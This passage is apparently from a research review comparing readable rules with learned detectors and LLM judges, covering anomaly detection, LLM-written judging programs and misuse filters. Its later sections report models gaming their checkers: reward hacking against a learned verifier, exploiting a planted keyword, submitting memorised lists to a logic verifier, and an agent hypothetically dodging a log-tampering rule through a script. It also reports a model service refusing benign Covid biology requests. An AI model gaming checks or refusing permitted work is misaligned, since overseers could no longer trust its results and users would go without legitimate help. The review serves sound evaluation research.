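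### Comparisons across many tables

In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues published a comparison that went beyond court and hospital records, using 20 public tabular data sets. They tested seven kinds of additive model, which add up one curve for each factor, against seven common machine-learning methods. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

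But the accuracy cost depends on the best available learned detector, which keeps improving. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented a new version of TabPFN in *Nature*. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new table within seconds. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees, the family of methods that includes eCART. An additive model that only matches boosted trees would therefore be less accurate than TabPFN on many small tables.

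An additive model is also harder to use by hand than a points score. A reader can look at each of 30 curves but would need a computer to add them up. Results for additive models therefore don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by switching to a score with five conditions. To find out how much accuracy a short rule would lose, developers have to fit one to their own data, as Angelino and colleagues did.

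### Programs that look for anomalies

Sensor readings have names, but a single reading may mean little. The rhythm of a failing pump can change while each reading from its vibration sensor stays within the normal range. Engineers have used both hand-designed formulas and neural networks to find such anomalies.

Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, had language models write programs for this task. The search worked as follows:

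1. The language model starts from a simple program that measures how far each reading lies from the average.
2. It edits the program, with instructions to keep it short and build it around a single idea.
3. A fixed testing system runs the new version and returns a score.
4. The language model sees all its earlier attempts and their scores, then edits the program again.
5. After about 100 rounds, or one hour, the search returns the version with the highest score.

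The search used no real anomaly labels. Instead, the testing system set aside the last 30% of each training series, added artificial faults to it, and scored each program on how well it found them. Some faults froze the signal, shifted its level or added a spike. Others stretched a cycle or copied in a segment from elsewhere in the same series, so that the values looked normal but the pattern didn't. Someone still had to choose which faults to imitate, and Berghaus acknowledges that the programs may miss kinds of anomaly unlike the artificial ones.

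The strongest search used Claude Opus 4.8. It ran once for single sensors and once for groups of sensors. The program for groups does the following:

1. It puts all the sensors on a common scale, using their averages and spreads in the training data.
2. It slides a window of 80 time steps along the data and removes each sensor's average level within the window.
3. It splits each sensor's signal into slow and fast rhythms and measures the energy in six frequency bands.
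4. It lists these energies, on a logarithmic scale, for all the sensors. With 25 sensors, the list has 150 numbers.
5. From the training windows, it calculates the average list, m, and a table, Σ, of how the numbers vary together.
6. It scores each new list, φ, by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, (φ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − m).

This distance accounts for which numbers normally rise and fall together. Suppose the energies of two pumps have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is about 4. If one is two above and the other two below, the score is 80, even though each pump is still two standard deviations from its own average.

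Berghaus tested the programs on 16 groups of data sets from TSB-AD, a public benchmark. The table gives average VUS-PR scores, which range from 0 to 100, combine precision and recall over all thresholds, and give some credit for alarms slightly before or after an anomaly. Time-RCD and OmniAnomaly are neural detectors, and Time-RCD was trained in advance on other series.

| Detector | Single sensors (11 groups) | Several sensors (5 groups) |
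|---|---|---|
| Programs written by Opus 4.8 | 53.9 | 35.2 |
| Programs written by GPT 5.6 Terra | 29.2 | 37.1 |
| Time-RCD | 50.6 | 26.0 |
| OmniAnomaly | 30.3 | 31.7 |

Compared with the published detectors, the Opus programs ranked first on nine of the 16 groups, and Time-RCD ranked first on three. The programs' average lead over Time-RCD on single-sensor data was only about three points, and results varied greatly between groups. On stock prices, for example, the Opus program scored 66.7 and OmniAnomaly scored 91.3. The programs need no graphics processor, and on data from several sensors the Opus program took about 0.05 seconds per series, compared with 1.9 seconds for Time-RCD.

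Results on a second benchmark, TAB, were similar, except that KMeans, a decades-old clustering method, beat the Opus program on single-sensor series. On TAB's 214 series from several sensors, the Opus program had a VUS-PR of 49.9, against 32.5 for the best detector from outside the study. On its 816 single-sensor series, KMeans scored 36.2. The Opus program scored 31.9, slightly above the neural detectors, including Time-RCD at 31.5.

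These results show that a search can find a short program that competes with neural detectors, but they don't show that it will do so reliably. Each language model searched only once for each kind of data, and the GPT 5.6 Terra program for single sensors scored far below the Opus one. A company without real labels would have to choose between such programs by their performance on artificial faults. Opus may also have learned from its training data which methods suit these public benchmarks.

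The programs are also only partly readable. Anyone who knows some signal processing can follow the code. Berghaus describes the programs as having no learned weights, but for 25 sensors they estimate 11,325 different values in the table Σ from the training data. Each value has a clear meaning, such as how strongly the slow rhythms of two particular sensors vary together, unlike the weights in the attack probes that AlphaEvolve designed. An engineer could look up any value but couldn't work out a score by hand.

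### What made the cost small or large

As with GATEWATCH, the choice of inputs often mattered more than the form of the rule. In one test on the single-sensor data, Berghaus kept the distance formula but replaced the features Opus had chosen with 22 standard ones. VUS-PR fell from 53.9 to 28.4, a drop several times larger than the gap between the Opus program and Time-RCD.

Differences in inputs probably explain much of eCART's lead over NEWS as well. Two of eCART's most important inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure over the previous 24 hours, and none of the other five scores includes either. The current version of NEWS also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out. Designers could add such inputs to a points score. Edelson and colleagues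 also credit eCART's decision trees, which handle missing values and combinations of factors well. Because they didn't fit a points score to eCART's inputs, their figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable form and how much by leaving information out.

The measure of performance can hide the value of extra inputs. Lin and colleagues compared logistic regressions with five and fifteen inputs on two other sets of offender records. The extra inputs hardly changed the share of correct verdicts, because few people had an estimated risk above 50% and the best verdict was almost always "no". But they improved the ranking of people by risk. In one set, 9% of the people returned to prison. The half that the fifteen-input model ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the checklist already in use. This improvement didn't require a black box,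 because a person can read fifteen weights.

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. When the same researchers predicted arrests for violent crime, COMPAS and their regression were both right 89% of the time. Only 11% of defendants were later arrested for violent crime, so a rule that predicted no arrests at all was also right 89% of the time. Ties like this could wrongly suggest that readability doesn't reduce accuracy.

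Finally, readable rules lost the least accuracy where the recorded facts were weak predictors of the outcome. In the Florida records, every method was wrong about a third of the time, which fits the argument that noisy data allow many equally good models, some of them simple. Deterioration in hospital patients was easier to predict from the available measurements, and a learned detector with more inputs was clearly more accurate than the readable rule.

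## The accuracy cost on free text: programs written by language models

Chat messages don't come with columns for features such as threats or refusals, so a readable rule has to find these in the words before it can count them. Traditionally, people have written lists of phrases for the rule to search for, but such lists miss paraphrases and match innocent uses. A list of threats might include "pay up or else" but would probably miss "it would be a shame if your shop burned down", and it would also match "pay up or else" in a crime novel.

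A list of phrases can fail even on a narrow question, such as whether a model complied with a harmful request. A tester can search the model's answer for refusals such as "I can't help with that", but an answer with no such phrase may still be off topic or too vague to help anyone. For this reason, *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) uses phrase matching only to count refusals, and has GPT-4.1 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10.

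Tests of agents often divide the work in a similar way. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies fixed checks to what a program can verify directly, such as the arguments an agent passed to a tool or a change in the state of its environment. An LLM judge decides the cases that depend on what a request or an action means. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, runs its fixed rules first. A judge then checks for harm the rules miss, such as when several harmless-looking actions add up to a harmful one, or when an agent tells the user to run a dangerous command instead of running it.

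Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend what fixed code can judge by having language models write judging programs, which then run without calling a model. A language model can quickly write long lists of synonyms, patterns and exceptions that would take a person days, but the finished program still works only with the words in the text it is given.

### A committee of programs

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced PAJAMA, a system that uses programs to decide which of two answers to a question is better. GPT-4o wrote the 52 programs for about five cents. The programs for safety and factual accuracy relied on small neural classifiers, so people could not read how the system made those two judgments.

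The full version, which Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) describe in *Codifying the Judge*, tells the writing model not to use heavy machine-learning libraries. It works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs for each collection of test data. Each prompt contains ten labelled examples and one of ten rubrics, which cover qualities such as relevance, completeness, logical structure, formatting and the use of specific evidence. A filter removes programs that are too similar to earlier ones.
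2. Each program scores both answers. The system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other.
3. The program votes for the higher-scoring answer if the difference exceeds its threshold, and otherwise abstains. The system sets each threshold, between 0 and 0.14, to whatever works best on up to 500 labelled pairs.
4. The system discards programs that do worse than chance on those pairs and keeps the best of the rest, which left between 8 and 21 programs per collection.
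5. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from how often the programs agree, weights their votes accordingly, and returns the probability that the first answer is better.
6. If every program abstains or the probability is close to 50%, the system can pass the pair to an LLM judge.

Weighted voting can overrule a majority. Suppose one program is right 80% of the time and picks answer A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and pick B. If the programs err independently, and A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds in favour of A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or about 1.8 to 1. A therefore has a 64% chance of being better, although most of the programs picked B.

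The programs measure quality through surface signs. *CARE* (2026) gives the example of a program that scores coherence by checking whether the names in the question reappear in the answer. An answer that repeats every name but makes no sense would pass this check.

Huang, Qiu and Sala compared the committees with 22 LLM judges on 17,594 pairs of answers. The last column gives the highest score any single judge reached on each line.

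| Collection | Who decided the right answer | Programs | GPT-5 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.13% | 95.08% | 97.97% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.78% | 96.42% | 98.64% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.38% | 82.64% | 82.66% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.23% | 68.35% | 76.65% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.82% | 72.12% | 73.67% |
| All pairs | | 78.11% | 85.72% | 87.77% |

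Huang and colleagues' programs scored 78.11%, nearly 10 percentage points below two of the judges in the same tests. GPT-4.1 scored 87.68%, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, scored 87.77%. Huang and colleagues compare their result with that of GPT-5, which scored 85.72% and which they call the strongest proprietary judge.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the choice of test data. More than half the pairs are from JudgeLM and Prometheus, where the "right" answer is the one GPT-4 preferred, so a language model judge may have an advantage because its preferences tend to match GPT-4's. On MultiPref, where the right answer is the majority choice of four people, the programs beat GPT-5 and trailed the best judge by only 4.4 points, and on Preference-700K they came within 6 points of the best judge. No judge scored above 77% on either collection, which fits the argument that readable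 rules lose less accuracy when the labels are noisy. But the programs trailed by 12 points on PandaLM, where people also chose the right answers.

In exchange, the programs are much faster, judging 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor. OLMo-2-13B, an LLM judge with similar accuracy (79.70%), judged 9.3 a second on a graphics processor. GPT-5 took about ten seconds per pair.

A committee is harder to read than a single program, because an auditor who wants to follow a verdict has to read many programs, along with their thresholds and the weights of their votes. But in a separate test, a committee of 20 was right 71% of the time, while one program picked at random was right 62% of the time on average. When Opus wrote programs for JudgeLM without the rubrics, many were redundant, only 8 survived instead of 21, and accuracy fell from 81% to 67%.

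### Passing uncertain cases to a judge

Sending doubtful pairs to an LLM judge recovers some of the lost accuracy. How much depends on the judge:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 77.98% | 78.15% |
| 42.1% | 82.20% | 84.76% |
| 80.7% | 81.93% | 86.88% |
| 100% | 81.63% | 87.70% |

Combining the readable code with the weaker judge was slightly more accurate than using either alone, and more than twice as fast as the judge alone. With the stronger judge, sending it 42% of pairs closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the code and the judge, but no combination matched the judge alone. At that setting, people can trace the verdict through the code for only 58% of pairs, though they can tell which pairs those are.

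The programs' votes were a better guide to which pairs to send to the judge than the length of the question or answers. They did about as well as a small neural network trained for the purpose on 78,930 examples. But this method has the usual weakness of two-stage filters. If the programs are confidently wrong about a pair, for instance because they all reward an answer for listing invented numbers and dates, the pair never reaches the judge.

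### Editing a program to remove a bias

*CARE* warns that judging programs may inherit the biases of the language models that wrote them. Developers can try to remove such a bias by changing the code. Huang, Qiu and Sala tested this with the eight programs they had kept for Prometheus.

They took pairs of answers of equal quality and altered one answer in each pair without improving it, for example by adding headings and emojis, fake citations or padding. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which this changed the verdict, and the win rate is the share in which the altered answer won. For position bias, they only swapped the order of the answers, so there was no win rate. After the first round of tests, they gave the coding agent Claude Code descriptions of the other four biases and had it revise the programs. Among other changes, it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and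 headings that end in a colon.

| Bias | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Rich formatting | 23.13% | 13.74% | 48.92% | 53.28% |
| Fake citations | 20.30% | 17.29% | 47.10% | 43.17% |
| Gendered wording | 7.69% | 3.70% | 46.27% | 36.17% |
| Padding | 9.34% | 3.25% | 16.84% | 9.68% |
| Average | 12.09% | 7.60% | 39.78% | 35.58% |

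The edits lowered every flip rate that was above zero, but richly formatted answers won more often than before. Both can happen because an edit also changes verdicts on the unformatted answers. Suppose we add formatting to one answer in each of 100 pairs. Under the original programs, that answer wins 30 times before formatting and 50 times afterwards, with 20 flips. Under the edited programs, it wins 45 times before formatting and 53 times afterwards, with 8 flips. The 53% win rate is higher than before the edit, but it is also close to the 50% we might expect from a fair judge of equal answers.

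The programs have a lower average flip rate than most LLM judges partly because they score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect their verdicts. Changing the order flipped at least 40% of every LLM judge's verdicts. On the other four biases, the programs' average flip rate is 15.1% before editing and 9.5% after, compared with 9.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 6.1% for Gemma-3-12B.

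This was also a favourable test of editing, because the team tested for the same biases that Claude Code had been looking for. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the edited programs matched people's preferences as often as the originals did.

### Rubrics turned into code

A weighted committee can only add up votes, but a program can also contain exceptions and conditions. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn written rubrics into such programs, a method they call *ExecRubrics*. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, a program can switch to checks that reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning.

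For a question x and an answer y, the score is

E(y | x) = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(x, y) / Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ

Here fᵢ is the function that scores criterion i, mᵢ is the highest score it can return, and pᵢ is the criterion's points. The sum in the denominator includes only criteria with positive points. In the tests every pᵢ was 1, so if five functions, each with a maximum of 20, return 15, 12, 16, 10 and 14, the answer scores 67/100, or 0.67.

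Three language models each wrote three versions of the programs for each benchmark. One version used only basic Python, one could use two common language-processing libraries, and one could use a wider set of text-analysis tools. The table shows how often each method gave the better of two answers the higher score.

| Benchmark | Pairs | GPT-5.5 judging directly | Written rubric with a Qwen judge | Nine program versions |
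|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 255 | 64% | 52% | 40% to 53% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 90% | 76% | 67% to 91% |
| HelpSteer (general help) | 300 | 79% | 62% | 58% to 75% |

The programs did well on arguments but failed on medicine. In the HealthBench pairs, a doctor wrote the better answer, and a model wrote the worse one to fit the rubric for a different question. Even the best programs scored only 53% on the 255 pairs, which is no better than guessing, since guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%. Three of the nine versions scored 43% or less. Ties may explain part of this, because the measure counts a tie as a mistake.

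The best score in each row also overstates what a developer should expect, because a different version scored highest on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the best programs for arguments and the worst for medicine. Access to more tools raised its score on arguments from 76% to 91%, but access to the two common libraries lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 82% to 70%. A developer would need labelled examples to choose among versions, as with the anomaly detectors in the previous section.

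Dhole and colleagues conclude that their best programs outperform written rubrics on all three benchmarks, but this depends on how the judge model applies the rubric. On ArgQuality, the smaller Qwen3-14B scored only 65% when it answered yes or no to each criterion, but 90% when it rated each one from 1 to 10, about the same as the best program. The programs have a clearer advantage in speed. The fastest took about 0.009 seconds per question, compared with 1.7 seconds for the rubric judge.

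Some of the programs contain mistakes. The medical accuracy function that Sonnet wrote declares a maximum score of 20, but the points for its six parts add up to 19. This doesn't affect which of two answers wins, because both scores are divided by the same number. The mistake would matter if a company failed every answer below a fixed score.

GPT-5.5's program for arguments contains a mistake that affects its verdicts. The program adds 2 points if it finds a conclusion and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. It treats the word "so" as one sign of a conclusion, but the code looks for those two letters anywhere in the text, including inside "also" and "person". GPT-5.5's plain programs still chose the better argument 81% of the time. A program can therefore do well on a benchmark even if one of its conditions doesn't do what its name suggests.

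### A program for each question

A program can check text more precisely when it handles only one question. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tested this on search results. Its method, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each search query to grade how well each passage answers it. The paper compares these grades with those of trained assessors at NIST.

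One query was "when was the salvation army founded". The first program begins by defining the subject and the years it will accept:

```
SA = re.compile(r"salvation\s+army", re.I)
KEY_YEARS = {1865, 1878}
```

It then goes through each passage sentence by sentence. If a sentence matches a pattern for words about founding and also contains one of the two years, the program records strong evidence of an answer:

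```
if STRONG_FOUND.search(s) and jk.years(s) & KEY_YEARS:
    strong_sent_key = True
```

Finally, it checks whether the passage is mainly about the query, partly by measuring how much of the text shares no important words with it:

```
dedicated = jk.unrelated_share(query, text) < 0.45 and focus
```

The program returns four yes-or-no values: whether the passage is on the subject, has some answer, has the exact answer, and is dedicated to the query. A fixed formula, which the language model can't change, converts them to a grade:

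- 0 if the passage is not on the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has the exact answer and is dedicated to the query
- 2 in all other cases

The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. All three gave a 3 to a passage about William Booth founding the organisation in London in 1865, and so did NIST. Another passage, about the name coming into use in 1878, has an accepted year but nothing about founding, so the first program gave it a 1. The others gave it 0 and 1, and the average of 0.67 rounds down to 0, which was also NIST's grade.

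An auditor can dispute each of these steps, such as counting 1878 as a founding year. Opus chose both years without seeing any graded passages for this query.

The next table shows agreement with NIST, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. The LLM judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages at a time. For the last two columns, the program writer and the judge also saw 16 passages per query with NIST's grades.

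| Collection | Programs | Judge | Programs, 16 grades | Judge, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| News articles (Robust04) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
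| Covid research (TREC-COVID) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

On web passages from 2019 to 2022, the programs agreed with NIST about as well as Sonnet did, and better than Sonnet when both had the 16 grades. The team used the first three of those collections to develop and adjust the method. Sonnet did better on the news articles and Covid research, where the documents are longer and the instructions on what counts as relevant are more detailed.

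The 16 grades help partly because the team picked passages from every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. Choosing the three passages that a standard keyword search ranked highest is more realistic, but it barely changed the programs' agreement.

Organisations often use such grades to rank search systems. On web passages from 2019 to 2022, the programs' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with NIST's. A correlation of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs of systems are in the same order. But among the ten best systems of 2022, the correlation was only 0.24 without the 16 grades, so 62% of pairs were in the same order. A safety ranking of the leading AI models would be similarly unreliable if the models' scores were close together.

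Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and running them cost almost nothing. Sonnet is cheaper for a query with fewer than about 200 to 350 documents. A typical program has about 70 lines, so an auditor would have to read nearly 9,000 lines to check all 120 programs for the 40 queries from 2019.

### Mistakes that all the programs share

The programs made their largest errors on good passages that used unexpected words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained the idea by comparing anything in a wall that isn't insulation to a bridge for heat and cold. NIST and Sonnet gave it a 2, but the programs gave it a 0.

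In the 2019 and 2020 collections, the programs gave the lowest grade to 26% and 28% of the passages that NIST had graded highest, and four queries each year accounted for at least 90% of these errors. When Sonnet graded one passage at a time, it made the same error in 24% and 17% of cases. It also made some mistakes that the programs avoided. For example, for a query about what a baby nurse is called, it gave a 2 to a passage about the meaning of the name Fatima.

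Agichtein and colleagues found that disagreement among the three programs didn't show which queries they handled badly. This seems to conflict with PAJAMA's successful use of votes to find doubtful cases. But PAJAMA's programs come from ten different rubrics, while these three come from the same prompt and are likely to share blind spots. PAJAMA also looks for individual doubtful pairs, while Agichtein and colleagues looked for whole queries that went wrong. Either way, a company would need to check a sample of the cases on which its programs agree.

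Editing the programs didn't solve the problem either. When Opus saw a program's errors on the 16 graded passages and revised the code, errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement on other passages hardly changed. Adding "bridge for heat and cold" to the list fixes one passage, but the next writer may use a different comparison.

### Few tests of dangerous behaviour

Nearly all these results concern which answer is better or whether a passage is relevant, but a misuse filter has to pick out harmful conversations. One of the two answers in a preference test is always better, so the test can't measure how often a program would flag harmless conversations when harmful ones are rare. The news collection is closer to a filter's situation because only 3.5% of its test documents were relevant, and the programs had their lowest agreement with NIST on that collection.

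No published study appears to have directly tested how well programs written by a language model detect dangerous behaviour in free text. The medical programs include checks for harmful requests, but Dhole and colleagues give no separate results for those checks. Both PAJAMA papers tested safety only indirectly, by training another model on the programs' verdicts. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that this training made the model 2.7% worse on safety questions. In the 2026 tests, where guessing would score 50%, the trained models chose the better answer in 53% and 61% of safety pairs, depending on the training data. Models trained on GPT-4's verdicts scored 46% and 58%.

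The closest evidence comes from rules that check actions or software code. *AgentSpec* (2025) had a language model write safety rules for an agent that carries out household tasks. It reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but it also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be recall. If the 70.96% recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of unsafe actions. One rule meant to stop the agent from putting a lit candle in the wrong place didn't check whether the agent was holding a lit candle. *AIR* (2026) found that rules written by GPT-5 for several kinds of agent were effective overall, but that some were too closely tied to the examples and others were too abstract. It concludes that people need to check and correct the rules.

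Rules for finding malicious software vary even more in quality. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), a language model wrote 311 rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns. About half had a precision of around 97%, but nearly 40 had a precision close to zero, and 62 matched no malicious packages. Of its 452 rules for YARA, a similar tool, 65 also matched none. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that a language model's rules for detecting malicious messages were about as brittle as people's but covered a narrower range of messages.

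ExecJudges would also be hard to extend to detecting misuse, because its accuracy depends on having separate programs for each query and developers can't know in advance what people will ask. When Agichtein and colleagues had Opus write a single program for all queries, agreement with NIST fell to between −0.09 and 0.12. A company could instead write programs for each part of its policy, such as threats or requests about nerve agents, but each would have to cover far more wordings than a program for a query about the Salvation Army.

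The other obstacle is that the language model may refuse to write the program. For five Covid queries about the virus's biology, Anthropic's service refused some of the team's requests on every attempt, so the team had to leave those queries out.

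## What happens when the scored system adapts to the rule

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from fixed test data. In use, people reword their requests to get past a filter, and a model in training shifts towards whatever earns reward. A rule that catches 95% of bad cases this month may therefore catch far fewer next month.

Anyone who can read a scoring rule can see how to get round it, and Dhole and colleagues warn that even their own judging programs could be gamed. An agent that knew the points rule for log tampering, for example, could get round it by altering the logs through a script. A learned detector may have flaws that nobody can see, and training a model against it amounts to a long search for those flaws. Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from verifiers, because researchers can often check independently whether an answer is right and so measure how far the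 reward has drifted from the truth.

### DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek first used only rewards from rules to train a model to reason. A program compared the model's mathematics answers with known answers and ran its code on test cases. Another rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for marking its reasoning separately from its answer. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

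DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

The scale of the training helps to explain the worry. At each of 10,400 steps, the model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million scored answers. The training method compares each answer with the others to the same question:

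advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer that scored 1 then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely, so it reinforces a wrong answer that scores 1 as much as a right one. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

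DeepSeek used learned rewards for general questions, whose answers no simple rule could judge. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled answers. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Strict rules and gullible models

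In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on 8,000 answers to mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o label each answer as right or wrong, after confirming that its labels closely matched people's. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were right, but their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected about one right answer in seven. For example, a rule may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

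Recall fell as the models that wrote the answers improved, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match by rule. Recall fell to 78% on one challenging set of problems and was below 60% on general science questions.

To recover some of the lost answers, the team added a small language model to recheck answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

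The team then fine-tuned the small language model to make it a better verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. When the team used it to train another model, however, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model in training had learned to get the verifier to accept answers with no mathematical content. Even its best version scored only 55.6%, and later versions scored lower.

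The rules in the hybrid had high precision, but they could not prevent this because an answer passed if either verifier approved it. An answer that the language model wrongly approved would pass even if the rules rejected it.

This result supports DeepSeek's decision, but another learned verifier in the same study, xVerify, was hard to fool. It is also a language model, but it gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The version of xVerify they later used in training accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of the six kinds they present as representative, while one verifier that wrote out its reasoning accepted 77.9% of one kind. During training, the reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The team suggests that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances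 to influence the verdict.

The small language model was also easy to fool before fine-tuning, but the model in training didn't exploit it. The team guesses that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find the weaknesses. If so, a verifier that isn't exploited in one training run might still fail with a more capable model.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors like these. For a verifier, a "positive" is an answer it accepts. Its false-positive rate (FP) is therefore the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers it rejects. In a misuse filter, by contrast, a false positive is a harmless conversation that the filter flags. The review combines the two rates into a single number, known as Youden's index:

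J = 1 − FP − FN

On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J was 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J was 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. With the language model as the verifier, right answers earn 0.838 on average and wrong ones 0.336, so J is 0.502, about half of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

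Suppose the errors are random, depending only on whether an answer is right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that the model then improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But the theory doesn't predict every case. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4.

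An exploitable error depends on something the model can learn to produce, such as a phrase or a style of answer, so J can change during training. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, that the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers, and that the verifier makes no other mistakes. Before training, J is 0.99, and the verifier would look almost perfect in a test on a fixed set of answers. If the model learns to use the phrase every time, the verifier accepts every answer and J falls to 0.

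In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic. In one version, any answer containing a chosen keyword earned full marks. One model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a correct checker. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the model learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the keyword was the name of a programming language, the model began writing programs and making up their results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

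How often an error occurs still matters, because a model can't reinforce an answer it never gives. The damage depended on how often the model used the keyword at the start and on how much better than average those answers scored. When the keyword earned undeserved marks only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. But the overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau.

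False negatives usually did less harm than false positives, because the model could learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. Rules that compare an answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, which rewards the model for being wrong. This difference is a better argument for DeepSeek's choice than J alone. Gupta and Joshi add that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only if the model can learn to trigger the judge's false positives. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

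Occasional checks by a more reliable verifier can limit the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make training slow down instead of plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a correction based on selective audits. In one language model whose reward had been rising while its answers got worse, the correction reversed the trend.

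### Readable checkers that models gamed

Some rules check only a stand-in for what the developers want, and models can game those too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a logic task about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and must write a general rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program then applies the model's rule to the same trains and checks whether it sorts them correctly.

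A list of the eastbound trains also passes this check, although it explains nothing. GPT-5 mini never submitted such a list at its lowest reasoning setting, but it did so 32 times at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Across all the models tested, the shortcut was used 458 times in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 times in the easier half. Some of the lists were written in the form of a general rule. GPT-4o and the other models that had not been through this kind of training never used the shortcut.

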